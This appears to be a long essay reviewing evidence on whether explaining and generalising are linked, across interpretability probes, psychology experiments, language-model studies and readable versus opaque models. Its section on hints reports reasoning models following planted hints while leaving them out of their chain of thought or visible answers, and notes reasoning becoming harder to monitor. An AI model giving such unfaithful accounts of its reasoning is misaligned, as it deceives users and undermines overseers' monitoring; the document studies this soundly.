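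The paper's own experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's activations. If a probe can predict from the activations whether a film review is favourable, researchers may conclude that the network represents sentiment. The experimenters trained probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, and on 100 copies with random weights. The probes on the real BERT did much better than guessing in every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those for the random copies in any layer.

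Random networks can do this because much of the information is already in the input. Even an untrained network responds differently to different words, so a probe can itself learn which responses go with favourable reviews. In a similar test with parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. In a third test, probes were used to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's activations for their names. The final layers clearly beat the random versions, but much of the geographic information was already in the input to the first layer. The comparison with random networks therefore eliminated the first finding and weakened the other two.

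This criticism applies much less to the account of the clock network. A random network cannot add, and the trigonometric algorithm explains correct answers to thousands of sums outside the network's training data. The skulls are a more doubtful case, because the judgement that one network is orderly rests partly on how its neurons look. Picbreeder networks include neurons that compute symmetrical functions such as a bell curve, and one of their inputs, the distance from the centre, is already symmetrical. It would help to know how orderly a network of the same shape looks with random weights.

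Several incompatible explanations may also fit the same network equally well, a problem that better statistics will not solve. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a very small system. The input is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. If a researcher disables B by setting it to 0, the output is still correct, so A alone seems to explain the behaviour. Disabling A instead makes B alone seem to explain it. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

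An intervention that ordinary inputs never produce does settle the question. Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 changes the output to 1, which would be impossible if only B mattered. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the account that only A matters, leaving the correct one, in which both do. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. The researcher is then in much the same position as Marcus's copying networks, because the candidates will differ only in cases that nobody has tried.

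## Experiments with people: does explaining help learners generalise?

Saba cites a psychology paper when he links explaining with generalising in his post for Communications of the ACM. In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, Williams and Lombrozo (2010) taught people to tell two kinds of alien robot apart and asked some of them to explain what they saw.

### Glorps and drents

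Each learner received a sheet with pictures of eight robots, four labelled "glorp" and four "drent". Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, so a rule about body shape sorted six of the eight correctly. Colour did not help to tell the two groups apart. A rule about feet sorted all eight correctly but was harder to spot, because every robot had feet of a different shape. Learners had to think of the feet as pointy or flat to notice that all the glorps had pointy feet and all the drents had flat ones.

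In the first experiment, each robot appeared on a screen for 50 seconds. Half of the 150 learners typed an explanation of why it might be a glorp or a drent, while the others typed a description of it. Everyone then sorted new robots and wrote down what they thought the difference was. Of the 75 explainers, 26 reported the foot rule, compared with only 6 of the 75 describers. Most describers (40) reported the body rule, compared with 14 explainers. Explainers were also better at sorting robots with new foot shapes, so they had not just memorised which feet went with which label.

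Closer attention to the feet can't account for this, because the describers mentioned feet more often than the explainers did. But the describers tended to name the particular shape, such as a triangle, while the explainers more often used general terms like "pointy". Explaining made people more likely to find the rule that covered every case, but not more likely to find a rule at all, since 40 explainers and 46 describers reported one of the two rules.

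Describing the robots might have held people back, so Williams and Lombrozo ran two more experiments with less restrictive comparison tasks. In one, they warned all learners about a sorting test, and each learner explained or thought aloud about only two robots. In the other, learners had two minutes with all eight robots and either typed explanations or studied however they liked.

| What the comparison group did | Explainers who reported the foot rule | Comparison group who reported it |
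|---|---|---|
| Described each robot | 26 of 75 | 6 of 75 |
| Thought aloud about two robots that fitted the body rule | 22 of 60 | 8 of 60 |
| Thought aloud about the two robots that broke the body rule | 26 of 60 | 8 of 60 |
| Studied freely | 17 of 60 | 8 of 60 |

The experimenters decided who had to explain, so this is good evidence that asking people to explain led them to a broader rule. The effect is large, although in every version most explainers still missed the foot rule.

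Williams and Lombrozo attribute the effect to what people expect of an explanation. Explaining a friend's cold by saying that he caught a germ treats the cold as an instance of a general pattern, and people prefer patterns that cover more cases. Someone who has to explain why a round-bodied robot is a glorp can't use the body rule, so they have a reason to keep looking for a rule that fits.

The experiments don't fully address Saba's argument. Williams and Lombrozo varied whether people tried to explain, not whether they could, and many of those who tried found the poorer rule or none. Another difference is that the learners were explaining the robots, whereas Saba complains that AG2 can't explain its own answers.

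### Self-explanation in education

Educational psychologists had been studying something similar for two decades, under the name **self-explanation effect**. Early studies found that students who explained material to themselves as they worked tended to learn more. That could mean that students who understand more have more to explain. Bisra (2020) points this out in *Inducing self-explanation* and reports a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies in which only some learners were prompted to explain. Nearly all were randomised experiments.

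The measure of the effect is g, roughly the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group:

g = (average with prompts − average without prompts) / standard deviation

Across 69 comparisons with 5,917 learners, the effect size (g) was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.65. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a Technical University of Munich appraisal of this research, explains that this means slightly more than 70% of the learners with prompts did better than the average learner without them.

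The pooled effect of self-explanation on transfer, meaning the use of what one has learned on new kinds of problem, was g = 0.53, almost the same as the overall effect. Williams and Lombrozo had written that self-explanation helps most with transfer, but Bisra found no reliable difference between types of test despite having expected one. So explaining seems to help people learn, and generalisation improves along with the rest. In *Promoting Transfer*, Rittle-Johnson (2006) found the same thing in a single experiment with 85 children aged 8 to 11. The children worked on problems about mathematical equivalence, the idea that both sides of an equals sign have the same value. Some were taught a procedure and others had to invent one, and explaining improved transfer in both groups.

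Some of the benefit may come from spending longer on the material. In a 1994 experiment, 13- and 14-year-olds who explained each line of a text about blood circulation learned more than those who read each line twice, but they also took about an hour longer. Both groups were confirmed to have spent the same time in only five of the comparisons in Bisra's analysis, and for those g was 0.41. In McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012), one group of children solved extra problems in the time that another group spent explaining, and the two groups had much the same results.

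In the six studies that compared writing an explanation with reading one written by a teacher, learners who wrote their own did better by 0.35. The content of the explanation therefore does not account for the whole benefit.

What people explain may matter much more. Prompts to explain a concept had an average effect of 0.87, compared with 0.42 for prompts to justify a choice and 0.19 for prompts to explain one's own planning or performance. The last effect is small enough to be chance, and the estimate is shaky because it comes from only three studies. Still, it is a reason not to assume that talking about one's own thinking helps as much as explaining the subject.

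Research on mathematics teaching is less encouraging. Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, pooled mathematics studies and found small to moderate gains straight after the lesson, including on transfer, but they were more cautious about the evidence from classrooms. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* found that studying solved problems helps (g = 0.48), but that it helped less in studies that added self-explanation prompts. Those studies may have differed in other ways, so the prompts may not be the cause, but the result does show that asking for explanations doesn't reliably improve a lesson.

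### When the pattern has exceptions

If explaining makes people look for broad patterns, it should hinder learning when those patterns are unreliable. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder tested this in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013) with 240 people, who had to learn which of ten vehicles were called "Dax" and which "Kez".

Each vehicle had its own colour, so a learner could get everything right by memorising ten colours. Each description also had a clue about climate, such as "drives on glaciers" or "drives in jungles". For half of the learners, the Daxes were always the cold-weather vehicles. For the others, two of the ten clues pointed to the wrong category, a different two each round, so nobody could learn the climate pattern and then memorise its exceptions. Everyone guessed, saw the right answer, and then either explained it or thought aloud. They repeated this until they got all ten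 right or had done fifteen rounds.

When the climate pattern had exceptions, 52% of the explainers never got all ten right, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. The explainers kept going back to the climate and learned the colours less well. When the pattern had no exceptions, the explainers were slightly faster than the others, but the difference could have been due to chance.

In a second experiment, learners had to remember which of ten people often gave to charity. Age and personality predicted this either perfectly or with exceptions, and the name and photograph always identified the person. The comparison group expected to give explanations later, so both groups had the same reason to think an explanation existed. As in the first experiment, explaining led to more mistakes when the patterns had exceptions. The extra mistakes were mainly about the exceptional people, and explainers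 were still making them in the fifth and last round, after repeatedly seeing the correct answers.

The explainers failed at this task, which rewarded memorising, because they held on to the climate rule even though the feedback kept contradicting it. For a vehicle in a new colour, the rule would still be right about eight times in ten, while memorised colours would be useless. Williams and colleagues accept that ignoring exceptions is sometimes the better policy, for instance when the data are noisy. But the explainers weren't deliberately giving up accuracy on the task to do better on future vehicles. A learner can therefore have a clear, general explanation and be wrong because of it.

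Explaining can also lead learners to neglect evidence. Williams and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Deanna Kuhn and Jared Katz in which students practised explaining causal claims. Afterwards, the students were more likely to defend such claims with a plausible mechanism and to ignore data on whether the supposed cause and effect occurred together.

### Skill without a stated rule

Psychologists have also studied the opposite case, in which people perform well but can't say how. In 1967 Arthur Reber asked people to memorise strings of letters that looked random but came from an artificial grammar, a small set of rules about which letters may follow which. He told them only afterwards that there were rules, and asked them to judge whether new strings obeyed them. People in such experiments typically get 60% to 70% right, compared with 50% by guessing, but can say very little about the rules.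 Reber called this **implicit learning** and argued that people had picked up the structure of the grammar unconsciously.

Critics replied that these people might know something simpler and know it consciously. Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau showed in 1990 that people who had studied only pairs of letters sorted new strings nearly as well as people who had studied whole strings. A learner who remembers that "TX" was common and "XT" never appeared can do fairly well without knowing any grammar. She couldn't state the rules if asked, but she might be able to say which pairs looked familiar. David Shanks and Mark St. John argued in 1994 that most of the evidence for unconscious learning fails because the experimenters hadn't asked about the knowledge people were using. But Zoltan Dienes and colleagues found that people sorted strings better than chance even when they said they were guessing.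 That is harder to explain as conscious knowledge, though some people may say "guessing" when they mean "not very sure".

Researchers have a similar dispute about transfer. Reber found in 1969 that practice with one set of letters still helped when he swapped in new letters and kept the grammar, which suggests that people had learned something abstract. Lee Brooks and John Vokey suggested in 1991 that people might instead be noticing a resemblance to particular strings they had studied. For example, "BDDDB" has the same pattern of repeats as "TXXXT", and a person can see this without knowing any rules. People also usually perform worse with new letters than with the old ones.

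Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent (1984) used a task closer to a real job. People ran a simulated sugar factory by choosing the number of workers in each period, with the aim of keeping output at 9,000 tons. They didn't know that output followed this formula:

new output = 2 × workers − previous output + a small random amount

Output here is in thousands of tons and workers are in hundreds. The factory is hard to manage because each output depends partly on the previous one. Suppose it is producing 6,000 tons and the manager hires 900 workers and keeps them. Ignoring the random part, output then alternates between 12,000 and 6,000 tons indefinitely.

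With practice, people got better at running the factory but not at answering questions about how it worked. Verbal instruction improved their answers but didn't help them run the factory unless they also had to think aloud while they practised. So in this task people could acquire either the skill or the explanation without the other.

But the skill may have been narrow. Dienes and Richard Fahey reported in 1995 that people did well mainly in situations they had already met, as if each had built up a table of what to do at a given level of output. This gives Saba some support, since in this case the knowledge people couldn't explain also didn't carry over well to new situations.

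Ordinary language is a better example of broad generalisation without explanation. In 1958 Jean Berko showed young children a drawing of an imaginary creature and called it a "wug", a word she had made up. When she showed them a drawing of two, most of the children said "wugs", pronouncing the ending as a z, as in "dogs", rather than an s, as in "cats". The choice depends on whether the vocal cords vibrate during the preceding sound, a rule few adults could state.

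## Tests of language models: stating a rule and applying it

The children who said "wugs" applied a rule they could not state. Researchers can look for such gaps more thoroughly in language models, because they can ask a model for a rule, set it new problems that the rule should solve, and sometimes trace the computation inside the network. If Saba is right that explaining and understanding imply each other, a model that states the right rule should apply it correctly, and a model that handles new cases should be able to explain how it does so.

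### Claude's account of how it adds

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They used a second network to break the model's activity into features, then worked out how those features influenced one another in producing the answer.

To add 36 and 59, the model combines two paths, both similar to rules of thumb that other researchers have found in language models. One path estimates the size of the answer, with a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60" switching on another for "a sum near 92". The other path uses only the last digits and looks up that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

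When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers found no trace of it in the computation. They think the mismatch comes from training. The model learned to add because training rewarded it for predicting the right number, but it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people wrote, and nothing in that process makes its explanation match its method.

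The hidden method is also surprisingly general. The feature for "6 and 9 make 5" is active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. It is also active when the model has to predict the publication year, 1995, of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Saba would be right to call the feature a look-up table, but the model uses it in text that looks nothing like a sum, even though it cannot describe the method.

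The method leaves out some of the computation, and the researchers chose examples in which it had worked, so they could in principle have missed a path that uses the schoolbook method. But changing the paths they did find affects the answer, and Claude's account leaves out both the estimate and the way the two results combine.

### Hints that models follow but do not mention

Claude answered 36 + 59 first and then gave its account of how it did the sum. Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, called a **chain of thought**. Each new word depends on the words already written, so these steps can contribute to the answer, unlike an account given afterwards.

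Whether the written steps contribute to the answer varies from case to case. When Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, its features showed it working out the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. In another problem, it was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the result was 4. The model cannot compute that cosine. Its features showed it dividing 4 by 5, and it then wrote down 0.8 as if this were the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the written steps changed to fit.

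Anthropic's researchers tested this on a larger scale in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), this time without looking inside the models. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice exam questions with and without a hint. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, the hints took six forms, including a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated answer A. Anthropic explains that some hints were correct and others deliberately wrong. When a model used a hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

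When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports that these rates fell to 20% and 29% on potentially harmful prompts, and that both models disclosed less on harder questions.

These models did not need to write anything down to follow a hint. As Anthropic's researchers acknowledge, the result is therefore weak evidence about problems that a model can solve only by writing out the steps.

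The results differ for newer models. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. It compares the model's private "thinking" text with the answer shown to the user.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of influenced cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the thinking text | 55.4% |
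| Only in the visible answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
| In both (the remainder) | 32.3% |

The thinking text contained an acknowledgement of the hint in about 88% of cases, far more often than in Anthropic's study. The models, the hints and the standard for an acknowledgement may all have differed, so the comparison is not a reliable measure of progress. The result does show that the explanation a user sees can leave out a reason that the model has just written in its thinking text. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its stronger model's written reasoning was harder to monitor.

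A hint of this kind is a shortcut placed in the question, and a model that follows it will fail when the hint is wrong. If the chain of thought accurately reports the model's reasoning, a reader can spot the shortcut before it does harm. This is how explanations should help under the inspection claim, but the explanation does not make the model less likely to follow the hint.

Models can sometimes recognise their own bad reasoning when they see it again. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) collected solutions in which a model had taken an illogical shortcut without acknowledging it, then had the same model judge each solution in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked out an illogical step in all 13 of its confirmed cases. But it also found fault with 40 of its other 56 solutions, so some of that success comes from a low threshold for calling a step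 illogical. Qwen 72B, a weaker model, recognised only 3 of its 10 confirmed cases.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Teachers take a good definition as a sign of understanding. A student who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, and a student who wrongly believes the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses this observation to define when a test is valid.

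Let X be all the statements and examples relevant to a concept. An interpretation f marks each of them as right (1) or wrong (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, so the set of human interpretations, F_h, is small. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which

f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S together imply f = f*

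A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must have the concept. This inference depends on the restriction to F_h, the set of ways people might interpret the concept. If a language model can misunderstand a haiku in ways that no person would, it can answer every keystone question correctly and still get other questions about haiku wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this **potemkin understanding**, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

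Saba's rule that whoever can explain something understands it may hold for people for the same reason, without holding for networks.

To find out how often models fail in this way, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly by sorting examples, producing an example that met certain conditions, or editing one so that it did or did not fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly but completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, then correctly judged that it did not.

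Models that had defined a concept correctly still failed 40% of the time both when producing examples of it and when editing them. They sorted about 28% of examples incorrectly, compared with 50% for random guessing. The reported failure rate for sorting is 0.55 because it is scaled so that guessing scores 1. Failure rates for producing examples ranged from 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62% for Qwen2-VL. Requiring models to sort several examples correctly, as well as define the concept, before they were tested improved the results only modestly.

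A model might have a stable but mistaken idea of a concept, or no settled idea at all. To distinguish these, Mancoridis and colleagues had each model produce an example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the example was genuine. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. They conclude that models have conflicting notions of the same concept. This conclusion fits DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, much less well. It scored only 0.04 but failed to produce correct examples 39% of the time and failed at editing 52% of the time, so it seems to have been consistently wrong.

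An automated version of the test gave an even higher rate, 0.62 on the scale where 1 is guessing. A model wrote a new question about a concept, answered it and then graded its own answer, and any grade other than the expected one counted as a failure. In one case Claude invented two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly called them third cousins, and then marked its answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues regard the rate as a lower bound, because a model that misunderstands a concept will approve its own wrong answers. However, a model can also contradict itself because it made a slip in a long chain of relatives, which is not quite the same as misunderstanding what a cousin is.

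The study's main weakness is that no people took the tests, so its claim that a person with the right definition would not make these mistakes rests on selected examples. Some of the tasks look hard for people too, such as deciding which psychological bias a stranger's Reddit post displays. Others may be hard because language models receive text in chunks that often hide individual letters and syllables, which makes rhyme and metre difficult whatever the model has learned about poetry. The seven models are also old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

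The gap between defining a concept and applying it is still a problem for Saba. A textbook definition appears many times in the training data, and a model can reproduce it without using it for anything else. The defence that reproducing a definition is not really explaining is as circular here as it was for MYCIN.

### Rules and answers scored together

Claude's account of addition and the potemkin tests each show a different kind of gap between stating a rule and applying it. To measure how often such gaps occur, researchers have to score both the model's stated rule and its answer on the same problem.

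The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the computer scientist François Chollet published in 2019, is a suitable source of problems. Each puzzle shows a few small grids of coloured squares and the grid each one turns into. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is an easier set of 480 of these puzzles, built around 16 basic ideas such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom".

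In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave these tasks to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to state a rule in words and return the finished grid. In the text version, digits from 0 to 9 stood for the colours. The researchers sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that did not fit the examples. When four people sorted the same 192 rules, any two of them agreed about 85% of the time.

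In one task the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude stated this rule. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule also fits the examples, but only by accident, since the colour numbers are arbitrary labels. It gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In Marcus's even-number example, the training data also fit both rules.

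With text input and access to Python, o3 got 76% of the grids right, while people working from pictures got 73%. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's, although the rules for another 19% of people's correct grids could not be classified. The people never saw the digits, so the digits could not have misled them.

The reported percentages also let us calculate how often the grid was right for each kind of rule the model stated, which bears more directly on Saba's claim.

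| Stated rule | o3, text | Gemini, text | Claude, text | o3, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intended rule | 96% | 95% | 77% | 51% |
| Another rule that fits the examples | 55% | 54% | 36% | 30% |
| A rule that does not fit the examples | 35% | 16% | 24% | 9% |

In every column, the models that stated the intended rule did much better on the new grid. This is some of the best evidence that articulation and generalisation are correlated in language models. It doesn't show that one causes the other, since an easy puzzle makes both the rule easier to state and the grid easier to fill in. Unintended rules also often happen to give the right result on the new grid, so they hurt performance less than one might expect.

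The last column shows why a model that states the correct rule may still produce the wrong grid. When o3 was given pictures instead of digits, it stated the intended rule on 40% of the tasks but produced the right grid on only 29%. For Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. Beger and colleagues found that the models often misread the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place. These errors affected about half of o3's picture tasks and three-quarters of Gemini's. So a model can fail to apply a rule it has stated correctly because it misreads the picture, and some of the failures in the potemkin study may have equally simple causes.

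The stated rule matched the model's grid in more than 90% of cases, including many where the grid was wrong, which makes it less likely that the models were reciting something unrelated to what they did. But a rule can match the output, as Claude's schoolbook account of 36 + 59 matches its answer of 95, and still describe a different computation. The rules were also not very stable. When the researchers ran 48 of the tasks three times, the type of rule stayed the same in all three runs only about 55% of the time.

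Beger and colleagues then tested whether models depend on the digits. They replaced each digit in the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles (the original ARC) with a symbol such as "?" or "#", leaving the rules of the puzzles unchanged. In two runs, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. The researchers infer that the model has adapted too closely to the usual format. That is plausible, but rows of punctuation may be harder for a language model to read than rows of digits. Shuffling the digits, so that 3 stood for the colour usually written as 7, would keep the grid equally readable while testing whether the model relies on the usual digit for each colour.

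Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested newer models on puzzles that could not have been in any model's training data. They wrote a program that generates puzzles in the style of ConceptARC, and checked 1,600 of them by hand. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the downloadable models they tried, filled in 63% of the test grids correctly. But each puzzle had ten test grids, and every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A solver who knew the rule and applied it without mistakes would get all ten right, so scoring each grid separately makes models look more reliable than they are.

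Mondorf and colleagues examined the models' internal activity but did not score stated rules. In that activity, puzzles clustered by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removal or movement, even when the puzzles looked quite different. The clusters did not follow the broader ideas people had used to organise the puzzles, such as "inside and outside". These networks evidently represent something more abstract than individual examples, using categories that only partly match the ones people would use.

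### Models that describe what they have learned

In the ConceptARC tests, the examples are in the prompt when the model states the rule. A habit that training has built into the weights is harder to articulate. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles or writing insecure code, without any text that described the behaviour. Afterwards the models could describe it. For example, a model trained on insecure code would state that its code was insecure. Researchers call this ability behavioural self-awareness, as in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025).

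Saba's argument gives least reason to expect this result, because nobody trained the models to explain themselves. A sceptic could say that the training made everything connected with risk more likely, both the choice of a gamble and the word "risky", so the description may be a by-product of the habit and not a report on it. Also, "I take risks" describes what the model tends to do, which an outsider could learn by watching it. Claude's incorrect account of addition was instead about how the model arrives at its answer.

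*Looking Inward* (2024) addresses the sceptic's point more directly. The researchers trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They then trained a second model on the same data about the first model's behaviour, but the first model still predicted itself better. Since both had the same outside evidence, the first model must have had some further access to its own tendencies. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. Here, however, the researchers did train the models to describe themselves, and they leave more complex situations to future work.

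If models can report only some of what they compute, that part may be represented differently inside the network from the rest. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) argue that it is in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They use a tool called the Jacobian lens to find internal activity that is ready to be put into words. The lens measures how each pattern of activity affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts, as Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* A pattern that tends to make the word "France" appear at some point in the output, whatever the topic, counts as a representation of France that the model could report. The researchers call the set of all such patterns the J-space.

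Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) takes its title from a theory of the human brain in which most processing is automatic, like adjusting one's posture without noticing, and a small part becomes available for speech and deliberate thought. A summary that circulated as *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)* reports that once "France" is active in Claude's J-space, the model can use it to name the capital, the currency or the continent. The summary also reports that when the researchers stopped Claude from using its J-space, it could still converse normally, with fluent, grammatical speech, and recall simple facts, but it lost its higher-order abilities.

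If these results hold up, they are the closest thing to a mechanism for Saba's link between explaining and generalising. The same small part of the network would hold both what the model can put into words and what it can use for new purposes. A skill stored outside that part, as addition may be, would be hard for the model to describe and perhaps also hard to adapt.

The lens selects patterns by their effect on the model's words, so it is unsurprising that the model can report them. The more important finding is that these patterns also support flexible use. Losing higher-order abilities does not show that a model has become brittle, which would require a test on shifted data. Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku carried over to tables and journal references although the model could not describe its method, so at least some general skills do not depend on the model being able to describe them.

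Outside scrutiny has been fairly limited. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache wrote a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), but in discussion with one of Anthropic's researchers and while the paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* applies the lens to a small example on a downloadable model, which makes the technique available to others but falls well short of repeating the experiments.

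### Saba's forecast and the ARC results

In his 2024 post for Communications of the ACM, Saba wrote that deep networks "cannot make any (meaningful) predictions" about data outside their training distribution. He described two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, failing a sliding-tile puzzle that a child could solve in minutes. He also predicted that language models would always misread sentences in which "Barcelona" refers at once to a city, a football team and a body of voters. Two models failing one puzzle is weak evidence that language models will always misread such sentences, so the prediction depends on his argument about architecture.

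The ARC tests are a reasonable check on it, since their designers meant each puzzle to require a rule new to the solver. According to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), GPT-4 solved 25% of the ConceptARC tasks. By 2025, o3 solved 77% from text without external tools. Those tasks had been public since 2023, so some may have been in its training data, but this cannot explain Qwen3.5-27B's score of 63% on newly generated puzzles.

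ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is further from ordinary training data. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them, but the best model at release scored 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation reports two scores for that model from the same day in September. The test conditions differed only in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages what it retains. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features designed by OpenAI.

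Saba's "never" looks untenable on either harness. A defender of Saba could object that companies now train their models on many similar games, so the test games are less foreign, and that GPT-5.2's trouble with symbols shows such adaptation can be quite shallow. This is a good reason not to treat the scores as a measure of overall generalisation, but it does not support the forecast, because Saba said that different training data would not help.

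His argument is stronger if the success comes from something other than the network. Written reasoning clearly contributes a great deal. In the ConceptARC experiments, the models without extended reasoning scored at most 15% from text, compared with 77% for o3, although o3 differed from them in other ways too. Giving o3 a larger reasoning budget raised its score from 68% to 77%. With pictures, the larger budget did not help by itself, but letting o3 run Python raised its score from 6% to 29%, probably because it could use image-processing software to read the grid.

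The picture results are compatible with Saba's view, because a Python program has the symbolic variables that he thinks networks lack. The text results conflict with it, because Python made no useful difference there and the network produced every reasoning step itself. Saba cannot easily treat those written steps as an outside aid, because o1 also reasons step by step, and he counted it as a network when it failed at the sliding tiles.

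The ARC-AGI-3 scores depend only on what a model does in the games. They are evidence against the claim that networks cannot generalise. But a model could achieve them without being able to state any rule of the games it won, and its weights could be as unreadable as those of any earlier network.

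## Readable and opaque models compared on tables of data

With tables of data, an analyst can measure how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using a readable model. The analyst fits a short list of rules and a neural network to the same table of patients or borrowers, with a row for each person and a column for each fact, and compares their mistakes on rows that were not used to fit either one. Large language models don't allow this comparison, because no readable program does what they do.

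### The chart of accuracy against explainability

Many people know the trade-off claim from a chart on which accuracy falls as explainability rises. The chart comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which showed it to prospective contractors in August 2016. Gunning (2016), in the slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, labelled one axis "Explainability (notional)". Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, reprinted the chart and called it a "notional graph". Deep learning sits at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end, but these positions are not based on measurements. DARPA used the chart to illustrate the methods it wanted to fund, which would be easier to explain and still perform well.

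In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls the trade-off a "myth". She points out that neither axis of the chart has a unit and that it is unclear which methods a fair version would compare. Comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018, for instance, would hardly be fair. Her own claim is narrower than "myth" suggests, namely that simple and complex methods often do about equally well if the columns of the table have clear meanings and the analyst has prepared them properly.

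Rudin had seen this while helping to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Accuracy improved more when people read a model, noticed a fault in the data, corrected it and refitted the model. Readability increased accuracy there because it helped people find faults, as the inspection claim predicts.

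Researchers had measured the gap in predictive power long before DARPA drew its chart. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand had shown more than 15 years earlier that simple models often reach over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining gap could still matter a good deal to a hospital.

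Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 items of information. A learning algorithm called CORELS produced three rules that predict arrests about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

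This is weak evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS isn't one. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. Apart from being readable, the three rules also require fewer entries, which leaves fewer to mistype. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% of forms with only age, sex and prior offences. But a mistyped age is likely to distort the result more in a list of three rules than in a score with 130 inputs.

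### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted columns. AUC, the measure also used for the bracket networks, is here the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived.

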